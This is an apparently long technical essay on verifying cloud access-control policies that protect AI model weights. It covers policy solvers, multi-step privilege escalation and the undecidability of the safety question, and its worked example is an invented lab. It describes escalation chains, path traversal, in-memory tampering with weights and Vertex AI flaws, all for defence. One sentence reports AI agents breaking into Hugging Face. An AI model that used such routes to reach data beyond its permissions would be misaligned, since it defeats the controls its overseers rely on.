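In 2008 Graham Hughes and Tevfik Bultan published a way to translate policies in XACML, a standard policy language, into formulas for a SAT solver. A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so the analysis has to limit how many values each attribute can take. This bounded analysis finds every violation within the limit but misses any beyond it.

The draft policy that let Notebook read small models is a good test of length limits, because its deny on weights/frontier-\* missed names where "frontier-" comes later. The shortest name that gets around the deny has 18 characters: eight for "weights/", one for any character in between, and nine for "frontier-". A search limited to 17 characters finds nothing, so the draft passes, and the owner can't tell from that result that the limit was too short. With a limit of 18, the solver returns weights/xfrontier-.

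A bound won't cause a search to miss anything if it is as large as the real system's limit. Amazon's storage service accepts file names of up to 1,024 bytes, so a search that covered names up to that length would miss no possible file, though the solver would have to handle more than 50 times as many characters. Other unknowns, such as how deeply groups are nested, have no natural limit, so an analysis that considers only two levels of groups will miss a contractor who gets access through a third.

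### Zelkova's false alarms

Zelkova doesn't limit the length of names in this way. Torlak, who works at AWS, describes its encoding as sound but not complete. That soundness depends on Zelkova's design, not on a machine-checked proof, although Torlak believes such a proof would be possible.

A sound tool can raise a false alarm when it doesn't know how the parts of a request fit together. AWS adds the number of the requester's account to each request as an attribute. Suppose the weights bucket allows anyone whose account attribute is 111, and the owner asks whether this policy admits Backup, which is in account 222. A tool that treats the role and the attribute as unrelated unknowns can return this request:

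```
role = 222/Backup  ∧  account attribute = 111
```

AWS would never produce it, because AWS fills in the attribute from the role's real account. Its own policy checks raise a similar false alarm when they cannot determine that account 111 belongs to the company's organisation.

The tool's designer could add a rule that the two account numbers must agree. But every added rule removes some requests from the search, and a rule that is wrong in even one unusual case may remove a request that the engine would allow, which would make the analysis unsound. A cautious designer may reasonably leave the rule out and accept the false alarm.

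### The parts of SymCert

SymCert, Torlak's framework for analysing policies in the Cedar language, has proofs of soundness and completeness. Torlak wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. SymCert can't check the example's bucket policies because Cedar policies don't govern AWS storage buckets. But a laboratory could use Cedar in its own software, such as an internal service that controls researchers' access to models.

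Suppose the invented company builds such a service. One policy permits evaluators to read any model file, and another forbids everyone from reading a file whose stage is "training". To check that nobody can read a model in training, the owner writes the unwanted access as a separate policy, which permits anyone to read such a file. SymCert then checks that no request satisfies both the real policies and the unwanted one:

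1. The symbolic compiler turns each policy into a formula, with unknowns for the principal, the file and their attributes.
2. The symbolic authorizer joins the formulas so that a request needs at least one permit and no forbid.
3. The hierarchy enforcer adds the restrictions that rule out impossible group memberships.
4. The solver cvc5 searches for a request that both sets of policies allow.
5. If there is one, the counterexample extractor turns the solver's answer into a request that Cedar can evaluate, along with records of the users, groups and files involved.

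The last step is hard because the solver's answer assigns attributes and groups to infinitely many possible files and users, while a real application has a finite set of records. The extractor keeps only what the policies, the request and their data mention. Earlier work on Cedar had no extractor, so nobody could prove that each reported violation corresponded to a real request.

### What the proofs cover

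The central theorem is that, for any policy and any well-formed request, Cedar's evaluator and the formula the compiler produces give the same result. Torlak first tried to prove this directly in Dafny, another verification language. The attempt took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of Cedar, and the proof was fragile and hard to maintain.

The Lean version splits the theorem into two simpler properties. Take a policy with the condition "the role is EvalRunner" and a request from Notebook:

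```
fill in, then translate:  Notebook = EvalRunner               →  false
translate, then fill in:  role = EvalRunner, role := Notebook  →  false
Cedar's evaluator:        is Notebook EvalRunner?             →  false
```

Interpretability means that substituting the values before translation gives the same result as substituting them after. Reducibility means that if all the values are already filled in, translation gives the same answer as Cedar's evaluator. Together they imply the central theorem, which takes only four more lines of Lean to prove. SymCert builds all its formulas from a common set of small functions, so Torlak could prove both properties once for each function and reuse the results throughout.

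The proofs revealed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors. A Cedar policy applies only if its condition evaluates to true, so a forbid policy that runs into an error blocks nothing. A compiler that treated the error as true would report a block that doesn't exist.

Two further theorems cover a complete analysis. If the solver is correct and the analysis finds no counterexample, Cedar denies every well-formed request in the set being examined. Any counterexample the analysis returns is a well-formed request that Cedar allows. Neither theorem guarantees that the solver will finish.

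The "well-formed" condition requires, among other things, that the application has a record for every user, group and file that the policies or the request mention. Torlak explains that without this assumption, missing records could violate nearly every interesting property. In the example service, a new checkpoint might appear before the service has created a record of its stage. Cedar then gets an error when it looks up the stage, so the forbid policy doesn't apply and an evaluator can read a model that is still in training. The proof is still valid because it doesn't cover requests for files without records.

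### The cost of the proofs

Torlak counted the lines of code and proof in each part of SymCert:

| Part | Lines of model | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and the functions that build them | 1,059 | 10,018 |
| Compiler | 318 | 6,520 |
| Authorizer | 16 | 411 |
| Hierarchy enforcer and extractor | 280 | 4,798 |
| Solver code | 566 | 0 |
| Total | 2,239 | 21,747 |

The models took 158 hours and the proofs 505, about 17 forty-hour weeks in all. Torlak gives the ratio of proof to modelling time as 5:1, but the logged hours give 3.2:1. Excluding the solver code, which makes up a quarter of the model and has no proof, raises that to about 4.5:1.

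Once the framework existed, Torlak modelled five new analyses in less than an hour and proved them correct in another seven hours. Two check whether a set of policies allows everything or denies everything. The other three compare two sets, checking whether they are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether one allows everything the other does. Additions to the Cedar language took longer. A developer who was new to Lean added support for dates and durations in eight days and 2,537 lines, and support for tags took four days. A team that extends a verified language has to allow time for this with each addition, or its proofs will cover only an older version of the language.

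Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The tool answered about 1,500 questions in 23 seconds and found possible mistakes in three applications, all of them redundancy or shadowing. A permit is shadowed, and so has no effect, when another permit already allows everything it does. These findings are weak evidence that the tool catches leaks, since a permit with no effect gives nobody access. But shadowing can be a clue to a leak. If somebody writes a permit for EvalRunner to read the weights and the tool reports that it has no effect, another permit must be broader than its author realised.

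AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source version of these tools, gives an example of the opposite mistake. A photo-sharing application lets people see their own photos and any public image. To make its single policy easier to read, a developer splits it into three, one of which forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive, because the forbid policy also stops people from seeing their own private photos. Moving the restriction on private photos into the policy that permits access to public images makes the new version equivalent to the original.

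### What the owner still has to assume

Even with a verified analysis, a clean result about the weights depends on five assumptions:

- the solver's answer is correct;
- the production code behaves like the model;
- the analysis includes every relevant policy in its current form;
- the person or program behind each request is the one its credentials belong to;
- nothing outside the policies grants access.

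Solvers have bugs, and because Zelkova uses whichever solver's answer comes first, a wrong answer from the fastest one would go unnoticed. For a bucket that holds model weights, the owner could wait until two solvers return the same answer. Some solvers can also produce a proof that a smaller, separate program checks, which leaves much less code to trust.

The proofs also don't cover the production code, so they don't fully support the promise in AWS's announcement that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". They apply to the Lean version of SymCert and its analyses, which developers rewrote in the language Rust for the production service. Every day, a test program sends random inputs to both versions and compares the results. Cedar's authorization engine is also a Rust program that its developers test against a verified Lean model, and AWS also relied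 on testing for its model of how policies combine. Daily random testing is strong evidence, but it can miss a case.

### Code that misreads requests

A correct policy and a correct decision procedure don't help if the software in front of them misinterprets the request. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) discusses four such flaws in firewalls and other security gateways. In one Palo Alto Networks product, the management page accepted a header that an attacker could set as proof that a user had logged in. In another case, two parts of the same interface interpreted a web address differently, so an attacker could bypass the login check. A flaw in a Cisco product let attackers bypass the fix for a similar flaw from seven years earlier.

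None of these came from a bad policy, so a solver that checked the policies would not have found them. The invented company could have the same problem if it put a gateway in front of the weights. Suppose the gateway lets Notebook read anything under weights/small/, and Notebook requests weights/small/../frontier-7. The path starts with weights/small/, so the gateway allows the request. If the storage software behind the gateway treats ".." as "go up one folder", it returns the frontier model.

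Iammongkol and colleagues generated their enforcement code from a specification. Their program puts the requester's role and permissions, the policy's rules and the request at fixed positions in a 75-byte block. The generated code accepts the block only if the requester is within a rate limit and at least one rule matches. Z3 helps prove that the code makes the right decision for every possible combination of bytes. Because the rules are part of the block, one proof covers every policy in this format, so changing a rule requires no new proof. Unused rule positions contain a number that no request can have, so an empty policy denies every request.

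The format has room for eight rules. The owner's table would fit in four: reading weights, writing weights, reading corpus and reading evals, with each role holding the permissions it needs. But the format has no wildcards, so a rule can cover weights/\* only if the gateway treats the whole bucket as one resource. Z3 needed more than 21 gigabytes of memory to verify a policy with 24 rules, and it ran out of memory with 32. Splitting the rules into groups of eight avoids this, but requires some unverified code to combine the results.

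Iammongkol and colleagues say they prove that a policy is enforced faithfully, not that the policy is secure. Their gateway will let Notebook read the weights if somebody has given it permission by mistake. Policy analysis would find that mistake but miss the misread address, so an owner who wants to rule out both errors needs both checks.

### Missing policies and borrowed credentials

Leaving a policy out of the analysis can hide access if the policy grants it, or cause a false alarm if the policy limits it. If the owner in the original example forgets to include Backup's identity policy, the analysis misses all three of Backup's unintended permissions. If the owner puts the key policy and the guardrail in place but leaves the key policy out of the analysis, the analysis will wrongly report that Notebook can read the weights. Even an analysis that includes every policy covers them only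 as they were when somebody collected them.

A formula also names a role without identifying who is using it. If an attacker steals EvalRunner's credentials, the engine treats the attacker's request as EvalRunner's and allows the read. Iammongkol and colleagues make the same assumption in their gateway, where they trust the login system to assign the right role. The code that assigns it is unverified, but they isolated that code so that a bug there can't corrupt the code that makes the decision.

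Keeping credentials safe is a much larger job than checking policies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue that sorts controls into 20 families, only one of which is access control. RAND estimates that an organisation could put the controls in place within six to 12 months.

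### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of data in 2023 in a way that a check of every policy could have missed. Its AI researchers had published training data on GitHub with a link to files in an Azure storage account. Wiz, the security company that found the link, reported that it opened the whole account instead of only the intended files. The link also let anyone change or delete files, including AI models that other people were downloading, and it would have worked until 2051.

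The link contained a shared access signature, a token that carries its own permissions. Anyone who has the storage account's secret key can sign such a token on their own computer. Azure then accepts a request with that token even if no policy grants the sender access. The rule for who could read the files was therefore closer to this:

```
access  =  (the policies allow the request)
           ∨  (the request carries a valid token)
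```

A solver that checks only the policies can correctly find that they admit no outsider, but the owner may wrongly conclude that no outsider can get in, when one could still use a shared access signature token. Adding these tokens to the solver's formula isn't practical because Azure keeps no record when someone signs one with the account's key, so nobody can list them. Storage logs can reveal a token only after someone uses it, and by then a thief may have the files.

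Azure lets the owner turn off tokens signed with the account's key, which is safer. The owner can then check one setting instead of searching for an unknown number of links. Tokens signed with a user's own login still work, but they can't grant more access than that user has, and they expire within seven days.

AWS has similar links, but a principal signs each one, and the engine treats any request made with the link as coming from that principal. If a researcher shared a link signed by EvalRunner, a stranger could use it to download the weights until the link expired, even though the report that only Trainer and EvalRunner can read them would still be correct. The owner can reduce this risk with a policy that denies requests from outside the office network, because the engine checks the address that the request actually comes from.

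### Access through faulty software and hardware

Some access involves neither a policy nor a token. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access without needing a policy to grant it.

Ordinary use can also expose data if the software that runs a model has bugs. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. The researchers sent both programs many overlapping requests and found 16 vulnerabilities, of which the developers have confirmed 10. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Each request was valid on its own, and the fault appeared only when several arrived together. A policy check considers one request at a time, so it could not have found this fault, even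 with a perfect model of the policies.

Attackers may also be able to change weights after a server has loaded them from storage. Eclypsium, a security company, demonstrated this on an Nvidia computing platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack altered the weights in the machine's memory in less than a minute, and one tampered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack never touches the bucket, so the bucket's policies would still correctly deny write access to everyone except Trainer. The attack requires access to particular management hardware on the network, and some security settings have to be off. Nvidia said strong memory protections can block it.

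### Verifying the rest of the stack

Verifying the software and hardware beneath the policies would leave less to assume. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND published a report in June 2026 on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centers that run trained models and protect them against the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends formal verification for the protocols that connect the parts and for other critical components. To keep those components small enough to verify, designers would include only the features that the facility needs.

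RAND believes such a facility is possible with existing technology, but acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would hardly be workable for a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day.

Existing systems are harder to verify because they contain so much code. Iammongkol and colleagues cite seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose verification required about 480,000 lines of proof. That is about 48 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about ten for SymCert. The Linux kernel, which runs most cloud servers, has tens of millions of lines of code.

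AI may reduce the work that verification takes. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, conceived and funded by RAND, in which Galois and Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed Linux kernel code with AI's help. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, those lines would need nearly 58,000 lines of proof. Galois hopes that AI can cut such work from person-years to person-days, but says it has yet to show this at scale.

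## Access gained in several steps

With the key policy and the guardrail in place, the authorization engine allows exactly the six requests that the invented company's owner intends, and Notebook can't read the weights. But this describes only the access each role has now. A role may be able to gain more by taking on another role, starting a job that runs as another role, or editing policies.

A principal's eventual authority is everything it can bring about through a series of requests, each of which the engine allows at the time. An owner who wants to prevent Notebook from accessing the weights has to limit Notebook's eventual authority as well as its current permissions.

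### A job that runs as Trainer

Suppose researchers want to launch training runs from their notebooks, so the owner lets the Notebook role start jobs that run as Trainer. AWS requires two permissions for this, one to start the job and another, PassRole, to give the job the Trainer role. Neither permission has to name the weights bucket.

The job makes its requests as Trainer, so both the job and the researcher who writes its code can read and write the weights. This gives two states, with one transition between them:

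```
state 0:  the researcher controls Notebook
              |
              |  Notebook starts a job as Trainer
              v
state 1:  the researcher controls Notebook and Trainer
```

In state 0, the engine denies the researcher's request to read the weights. In state 1, the researcher's job can send the same request as Trainer, and the engine allows it.

No policy changes between the two states, so checking the policies again after the job starts would give the same clean result. The checks described so far consider one request at a time, and each request here gets the decision that the owner wants:

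| Request | Engine's decision | Owner's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook reads weights | denied | deny |
| Notebook starts a job as Trainer | allowed | allow |
| Trainer reads weights | allowed | allow |

The fault comes from making the second request and then the third, and a formula about a single request can't express that sequence. A tool that lists every role with access to the weights will correctly list Trainer and EvalRunner and leave out Notebook.

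Notebook also gains write access to the weights through the job. Of the 24 possible requests, six are available now and eight eventually. In one respect, Notebook is less contained than before the owner's fixes, when it could read the weights but not change them.

### Taking on roles and editing policies

A principal can use another role's permissions through a job or by assuming the role. Every AWS role has a trust policy, a resource policy that specifies which principals may assume it.

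The key policy on the weights bucket lets anyone with Trainer's credentials decrypt the files, so the trust policy on Trainer also protects the weights. If Notebook could edit that trust policy, it could add itself, assume the Trainer role and read the weights. The owner would not find this route by checking only the bucket policy and the key policy.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives a longer example. IAM (identity and access management) is AWS's system of roles and policies. An administrator role in department 2 can create and edit roles in its own department, but an explicit deny stops it from changing its own permissions. A storage bucket holds classified files, and its policy allows roles from department 1 to read them and denies everyone else.

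The administrator can still reach the files in five steps: create a new role in department 2, give it broad storage permissions, assume that role, delete the bucket's policy, and read the files. Both original policies look careful, and neither gives anyone full access, so a scanner that searches for known dangerous patterns might not flag them.

The key policy would block this chain in the invented company, because deleting a bucket policy doesn't give a new role permission to use the key. The key policy wouldn't stop an administrator who can edit the trust policy of any role in account 111, since that administrator can assume the Trainer role.

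### The safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formulated the general problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They described access as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects are also objects, so one subject can have rights over another.

Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations with no loops or branches. There are six kinds of operation: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object.

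One of their examples is an "indirect" read, in which one subject reads a file through another that has permission. With the names changed, it describes Notebook's training job:

```
command RUN_JOB(s, t, o)
  if    start-job in (s, t)  and  read in (t, o)
  then  enter read into (s, o)
        delete read from (s, o)
end
```

Here s is Notebook, t is Trainer and o is the weights bucket. The command gives Notebook the right to read the weights and then removes it, so the matrix is the same before and after. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because in a real system the data could move while Notebook had the right.

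"Protection in Operating Systems" defines safety by whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given access matrix, can leak a given right to a subject that lacks it. Almost any useful system leaks in this sense, because an owner can normally give others access. The paper therefore advises leaving trusted subjects out of the matrix before testing it. For model weights, this means leaving out the administrators whom the company trusts to grant access, then checking whether anyone else can gain it.

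Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks if a command enters it into a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. Deleting Trainer's right to read the weights and then restoring it therefore counts as a leak, even though Trainer had that right at the start. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, argue that comparing with the starting matrix is more useful and was probably the intended meaning in 1976. They also distinguish between a right leaking anywhere, leaking to a particular object, and leaking to a particular subject and object. An owner worried about Notebook wants the most specific version, which is whether Notebook can ever gain a right to the weights that it doesn't have at the start.

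### Why no algorithm can always answer it

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof shows that a protection system can simulate any computer program.

They used Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is at one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a rule determines what the machine writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right.

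To build this out of access rights, they used one subject for each cell of the tape. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Suppose the head is at the second cell in state q, the cell holds X, and the rule is to write Y, enter state p and move left. One command makes the whole move:

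| Subject | Rights to itself before | Rights to itself after |
|---|---|---|
| First cell | W | W, p |
| Second cell | X, q | Y |

The command checks that the first subject owns the second and that the second has both X and q. It then deletes those two rights and enters the new ones. If the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

The Turing machine reaches its final state exactly when the right that stands for that state leaks. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine, for any program, whether it will ever reach a given point, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do. The result holds even for some fixed sets of commands, because one Turing machine can run every other machine's program.

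Tripunitara and Li showed that the more specific question about one subject and one object is also undecidable. But somebody can answer it on paper for the example, because there are only four roles and three buckets, and Notebook can't create new roles.

The tape can grow without limit because the commands can create subjects. Every real system limits how many objects can exist, so the question is decidable in principle, but answering it may still take far too long. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no command can create subjects or objects, the same complexity class as checking policies with wildcards.

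### Decidable cases

Restricting the commands can make the question easier:

| System | Difficulty of the safety question |
|---|---|
| Any commands | undecidable |
| No commands that create subjects or objects | PSPACE-complete |
| One operation per command | NP-complete |
| Take-grant | time proportional to the size of the graph |
| Administrative roles | PSPACE-complete |

If every command has only one operation, the problem is NP-complete. A short chain of commands can then produce any possible leak. The chain is quick to check, but finding it may take exponential time. The difficulty comes from commands with long lists of conditions. Harrison and colleagues describe a command that succeeds only if a certain number of subjects all have rights over one another. Finding such a group in a large network is known to be hard.

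Their proof for this case wrongly assumed that an analyst can ignore commands that delete rights. Under the 1976 definition, deleting a right can make a later leak possible. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake repeated in several textbooks and supplied a new proof of the conclusion, which was correct. The case has little practical use, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

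The take-grant model, developed in the 1970s, fixes the rules for changing rights in advance. Subjects and objects are points in a graph, and the label on each arrow lists the rights that one point has over another. If Notebook has the "take" right over Trainer, and Trainer can read the weights, Notebook can give itself the right to read them. If Notebook has the "grant" right over another subject, it can pass its own rights to that subject. Two more rules let subjects create objects and remove rights. An algorithm can answer the safety question for this model in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of objects.

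Starting a job as Trainer works much like the "take" rule, so the take-grant model suits the example well. But it lacks explicit denies, wildcards and conditions, all of which a cloud policy needs.

Administrative role models are closer to how companies manage staff. Their rules say who may give or remove a role. For example, a rule might let a team leader make an engineer a trainer, provided the engineer isn't also an evaluator. The safety question is whether a given person can ever get a given role. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues proved in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. They also connected it to planning in artificial intelligence, the search for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

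The order of the steps matters because of conditions such as "isn't also an evaluator". Somebody may have to lose one role before getting another, so an analyst can't just add up every role that each person could receive. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* that the general problem is PSPACE-complete for the class of questions they studied, and that several restricted versions are no easier.

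Simple rules make it easier for the owner of the weights to check who could gain access. If the roles that researchers and jobs use can't create roles or edit policies, the access they can eventually gain depends only on which roles they can take on or start jobs as. A computer can work that out quickly, even in a large company.

### Searching a graph of roles

In a graph of roles, an arrow runs from one role to another if the first can take on the second or start a job that runs as the second with code the first chooses. A role's eventual authority consists of its own permissions and those of every role reachable by following arrows from it.

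Suppose Trainer can also start evaluation jobs as EvalRunner, so that each training run can test its own result. The graph has two arrows, from Notebook to Trainer and from Trainer to EvalRunner:

| Role | Access now | Access gained by following the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | read and write weights, read corpus | read evals |
| EvalRunner | read weights, read evals | none |
| Notebook | read corpus | read and write weights, read evals |
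| Backup | none | none |

The count rises from six requests to ten. Removing the arrow from Notebook to Trainer would reduce it only to seven, because Trainer could still read the test questions through a job that it starts as EvalRunner. The arrow from Trainer to EvalRunner may be a false alarm if the evaluation job always runs fixed code that returns only a score, since Trainer couldn't use such a job to read the questions. A tool can't detect this if its input lists only who may start which jobs.

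Amazon uses this kind of search to review the security of its own services before launch. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues) describes a tool called Security Invariants that takes a snapshot of the resources in a set of accounts and turns it into a graph. Zelkova determines which arrows to draw by checking whether the policies let one resource access another. A second program then searches the graph for patterns that break Amazon's security rules.

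In one example, role R1 can take on R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach new policies to R1. R1 can therefore become R3 by way of R2 and attach any policy to R1, including one that grants administrator access. Checking each role separately would miss this loop, because no single permission lets R1 edit itself.

Working out which arrows to draw usually takes more computing time than following them. A company with 1,000 roles has 999,000 ordered pairs of roles. Barnett and colleagues reported a median time of 182 milliseconds for questions about combined policies. At that speed, checking every pair in sequence would take about 50 hours. Amazon shares such work among many computers, and Xu and colleagues report that Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in a day. In 12 sample reviews of about 2.7 million resources in total, it produced 3,546 findings.

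The teams that built the services marked 7% of findings as not useful. Most of those concerned risks that another control already handled, and only 0.1% of all findings were errors by the tool. This is good evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many routes the tool misses. Both figures also cover all the tool's checks, including simple ones for encryption and logging, so the rates for routes through several roles could be quite different.

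A search that follows arrows through a snapshot of the graph also can't fully account for steps that change the graph. In the five-step attack on the classified bucket, the new role doesn't exist when the search begins, and the bucket's policy denies access until somebody deletes that policy. A tool can treat permission to edit a policy as a violation on its own, as Amazon's does when R1 can edit its own permissions. But the tool has to model the changes to find out what access the edits could give.

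### Model checking with a limited number of steps

Shevrin and Margalit model how an attacker can gain access in several steps. A state in their model records the condition of every policy and the principals whose credentials the attacker holds. Each action that can help an attacker, such as editing a policy or taking on a role, has a rule for how it changes the state. The attacker can use an action only if the policies allow it in the current state.

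An edited policy could contain almost any text, which would give the model far too many states. They avoid this by giving each policy only three conditions: original, updated and deleted. An attacker who can edit a policy will make it as permissive as possible, so the model assumes that an updated policy allows everything and denies nothing:

```
policy allows  =  ¬deleted  ∧  (updated ∨ original text allows)
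policy denies  =  ¬deleted  ∧  ¬updated  ∧  original text denies
```

The engine's other rules still apply, so a deny in another policy can block the request. The model also includes a fixed number of spare roles and other resources that the attacker can create.

The search is a form of bounded model checking. The tool writes one formula for a chain of k requests, in which s₀ is the starting state and each later state follows from the one before:

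```
start(s₀)  ∧  step(s₀, s₁)  ∧  …  ∧  step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)  ∧  target reached in sₖ
```

The tool first checks a chain of one request. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's answer lists the actions in order. Otherwise the tool adds a step and checks again. Notebook can't read the weights in one step because the engine denies the read. With two steps, if the formal model includes training jobs, the solver would return "start a job as Trainer" followed by "read weights as Trainer".

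The owner can leave the starting principal unspecified and have the solver find one that can reach the target. Excluding each answer and searching again produces a list of the routes within the limit.

If the tool finds no attack, that rules out only chains up to the length it searched. In the simplest case, where roles can't create roles or edit policies, such a search can still prove that no attack exists, because the shortest attack never passes through the same role twice. With four roles, that attack has at most three moves between roles and one final request, so searching up to four steps is enough. Once attackers can edit policies, it is much harder to work out how many steps are enough. A technique called k-induction can sometimes prove that no attack exists among longer chains either, but Shevrin and Margalit left it out of their tool to concentrate on finding attacks.

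### Speed and results at a financial institution

Shevrin and Margalit tested the tool on data from a large financial institution with nearly 100 AWS accounts. They added mistakes to five accounts, each with 200 to 700 roles, policies and other resources. The tool took from under four seconds to 38 seconds to find attacks of one to five steps.

Much of this speed came from removing text from the problem. The tool gives the solver a true-or-false variable for each pattern that a name might match, so the solver doesn't have to reason about the names themselves. For a three-step attack in the largest account, this cut the time from 123 seconds to 11. With four or five steps, the version that kept the text often exceeded the 20-minute limit.

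Searches across accounts took longer. When given no starting principal, the tool found a two-step attack in 26 seconds for five accounts, 84 seconds for 20 and 389 seconds for 80. The paper's abstract reports a time under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts", but in these tests only the five-account search was that fast. The 80-account search would still be fast enough for a nightly check.

The institution's security team then used the tool on accounts it was preparing for production. The team ran 141 queries, such as who could read a certain bucket. The tool found at least one route for 99 of them and none within ten steps for the other 42. About 60% of the routes had a single step, so an ordinary policy check could have found them, and some gave access that the institution intended. The other 40% could be found only by analyzing several steps together. Only two routes were as long as five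 steps.

One fault came from a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing all the account numbers. Its deny statement still referred to a role in the original account, so it did not apply to the role with the same name in the new account.

Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. They count every route with more than one step as a real attack, which is probably too strict, since some administrators are supposed to be able to give themselves access. The team still found real mistakes before the policies went into use, and changing one policy usually closed most of the routes to a target.

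The tool can miss attacks because it covers only the actions that somebody has added to its model. These include running a short program under another role and getting the credentials of a virtual machine. If nobody has added the service that runs the invented company's training jobs, the tool won't find Notebook's two-step route. The tool's model also follows AWS's public documentation, which Barnett and colleagues later found to be incomplete in a few unusual cases.

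The model can also produce false alarms, because it doesn't include network addresses. It treats an attacker as meeting every address condition in an allow statement and none in a deny statement, which is cautious because it can only add routes.

Other tools start from credentials a tester already holds. In *SkyEye*, Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) point out that tools that examine each principal separately miss chains in which one role leads to another.

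### Job permissions in Google's Vertex AI

In November 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running AI models. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had discovered them. The first flaw closely resembles Notebook's route to the weights.

Customers can train or adjust a model with a custom job, which runs code they supply. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, the job ran as a service agent, an identity that Google manages for the customer. By default, this identity could access all the storage buckets and database tables in the customer's project. Somebody with permission to create a custom job could therefore read data that their own account could not.

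The researchers exploited the second flaw by deploying a model they had tampered with, which gave them access to the other models deployed in their test project, including the extra weights that customers create when they adapt a language model with their own data. An attacker without an account with the victim could have gained the same access if an employee had downloaded the tampered model from a public site and deployed it.

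Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* also reports. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it has an interest in publicising such risks, but Google's fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

A check of the customer's storage policies could have shown that the service agent had wide access, but not that anyone who could create a job could act as the service agent. That second fact follows from how the platform runs jobs, so a tool that only reads policies cannot find it. Someone has to add it to the tool's model as a transition, as Shevrin and Margalit did for AWS services.

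Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI agent that the researchers built and deployed on Vertex AI. The agent ran with a service agent's default permissions, which let the researchers read every storage bucket in the customer's project and some of Google's private software. Its credentials also had very broad settings for Google's email and document services, but the agent couldn't use these because it had no matching permission by default.

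Google responded by documenting more clearly which identities Vertex AI uses. It had also changed how developers deploy agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the software images that customers run. It advises customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs.

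The owner of the weights could follow the same advice. A fifth role that can read corpus and write to a new bucket for results would let researchers run experiments from Notebook without acting as Trainer. A separate release system could start the jobs that need the real weights. The graph would still need an arrow to Trainer from anyone who could change the code this system runs.

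## Where data goes after a permitted read

Suppose the owner stops Notebook from starting jobs as Trainer, and Trainer from starting jobs as EvalRunner. No role can now take on another, and the authorization engine again allows only the six intended requests. But data can still reach roles that have no permission to read it at its source, because a policy controls access to one location. Once Trainer has read a file there, it can write the contents anywhere else it has write access.

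### Two new buckets

The invented company adds two buckets to account 222, and the owner extends the guardrail to cover them:

- scratch, where Trainer writes charts and samples from each training run so that researchers can follow its progress in Notebook
- logs, where EvalRunner writes a record of each evaluation run

A new role in account 111, Curator, reads logs and adds useful text, such as error messages and the fixes that worked, to corpus. Five roles, five buckets and two actions give 50 possible requests. The engine allows 11 of them, and the owner intends all 11.

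Data can nevertheless take two routes that the owner doesn't want:

```
weights → Trainer → scratch → Notebook

evals → EvalRunner → logs → Curator → corpus → Trainer
```

If an engineer has a training job save a spare checkpoint in scratch, anyone using Notebook can download the frontier model. The weights bucket's encryption key doesn't prevent this, because the storage service decrypts the file when Trainer reads it, and reading the copy in scratch doesn't require that key.

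EvalRunner logs each test question next to the model's answer, which helps staff investigate failures. A few weeks later, Curator adds those logs to the training corpus, and the next model trains on the test questions. This raises the model's scores, so staff are unlikely to report a problem.

The earlier checks would miss both problems. Every request complies with the owner's reference policy, and a search for role changes finds none. No right leaks under the 1976 definition of safety either, because Notebook never gains a right to read the weights bucket, nor Trainer a right to read evals.

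### Noninterference

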